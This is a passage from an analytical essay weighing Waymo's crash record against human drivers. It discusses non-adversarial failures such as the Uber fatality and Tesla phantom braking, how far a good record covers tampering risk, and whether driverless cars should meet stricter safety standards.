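| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Missed stop signs would mostly add to the first row, where Waymo's advantage is greatest, while false braking would add to the second, where it is smallest. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into Waymos only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and the data are also compatible with no difference. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, and human drivers' mistakes may account for most of the crashes in the second row. The smaller advantage therefore doesn't show that Waymos brake without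 reason.

### Failures with no attacker

Driverless cars also fail without any tampering. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. US accident investigators found that its software had detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove over an exploding firework while carrying two passengers, and as many as five Waymos that blocked police and emergency crews heading to a shooting in Austin.

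The Tesla investigation involved far more cars. Many drivers reported that their cars slowed in sunshine on roads with shadows across them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions distant oncoming trucks as another apparent trigger. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. If the switch was the cause, removing a sensor made many cars brake for things that weren't there, which no known attacker has done.

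These failures make attacks easier to find, because an attacker can imitate a shadow or reflection that already causes them. They also give manufacturers a reason to fix the same weaknesses whether or not anyone exploits them. Tesla, for example, could change its software without knowing who, if anyone, was causing the braking.

### Whether a good record covers tampering

Waymo's record arguably already includes the risk from attacks. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, passing vandalised signs, cones and pranksters along the way, and its totals include any injuries that resulted from tampering. This sets a firm limit on past harm. Even if altered signs had caused all 15 junction crashes between vehicles, the rate would be one injury crash per 18 million miles, and nothing suggests that they caused any.

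A driving record can't predict attackers who have not yet tried, or who change their methods when one fails. It reflects the past value of N, which may well be zero for designed patterns. If the cars have never encountered one, 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about s. If they have passed ten without being affected, s could still be 26%.

An attacker who adapts would also raise several terms together. Testing a pattern on the right car raises s, choosing a busy junction raises V and c, and making copies raises N. If each of the four rises tenfold, the risk rises ten-thousandfold. The defender can also update the software or remove the sticker, but probably only after somebody notices the attack.

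The first argument is convincing about the present and the second about the future. The record is still somewhat useful for judging new attacks, because a car that rarely hits anyone at junctions is probably good at noticing crossing traffic, and that ability would still help if it missed a sign. It would help much less if an attack made the car brake for no reason.

None of this evidence covers cars with driver assistance. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because no other driverless company had published enough mileage, and their study did not include partly automated cars. There is therefore no comparable record to support an argument from good past performance for those cars.

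### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state road-safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If a car is safer than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road until it is nearly perfect will lead to more deaths.

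Others think the human average is a poor target. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues argue that human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not by itself make a car safe. They still regard both the average driver and a good driver as legitimate benchmarks.

Shared vulnerabilities are a separate reason to hold automated vehicles to a higher safety standard than human drivers. Two fleets can have the same average crash rate even if one has a flaw that an attacker could trigger in every car on the same day. Public confidence may also depend more on the worst event than on the average rate. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

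But a stricter limit on the average crash rate would do little about failures that many cars share, because a flaw nobody has yet exploited does not affect the average. Requirements aimed at shared failures make more sense. A regulator could ask how a car behaves when an expected sign is missing or its sensors disagree, how quickly the operator would notice several cars making the same mistake in one place, and how long a correction would take to reach the fleet. These tests would also catch ordinary failures, such as the braking that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls.

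The risk of attack is a weak reason to keep Waymo's cars off the road altogether. By the company's figures, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. To erase that advantage, attacks would have to cause more than four times as many injury crashes as the cars now have from all causes. No published figures show a similar advantage for cars that brake for signs while the driver looks elsewhere, so their makers have a weaker case for accepting the same risk.
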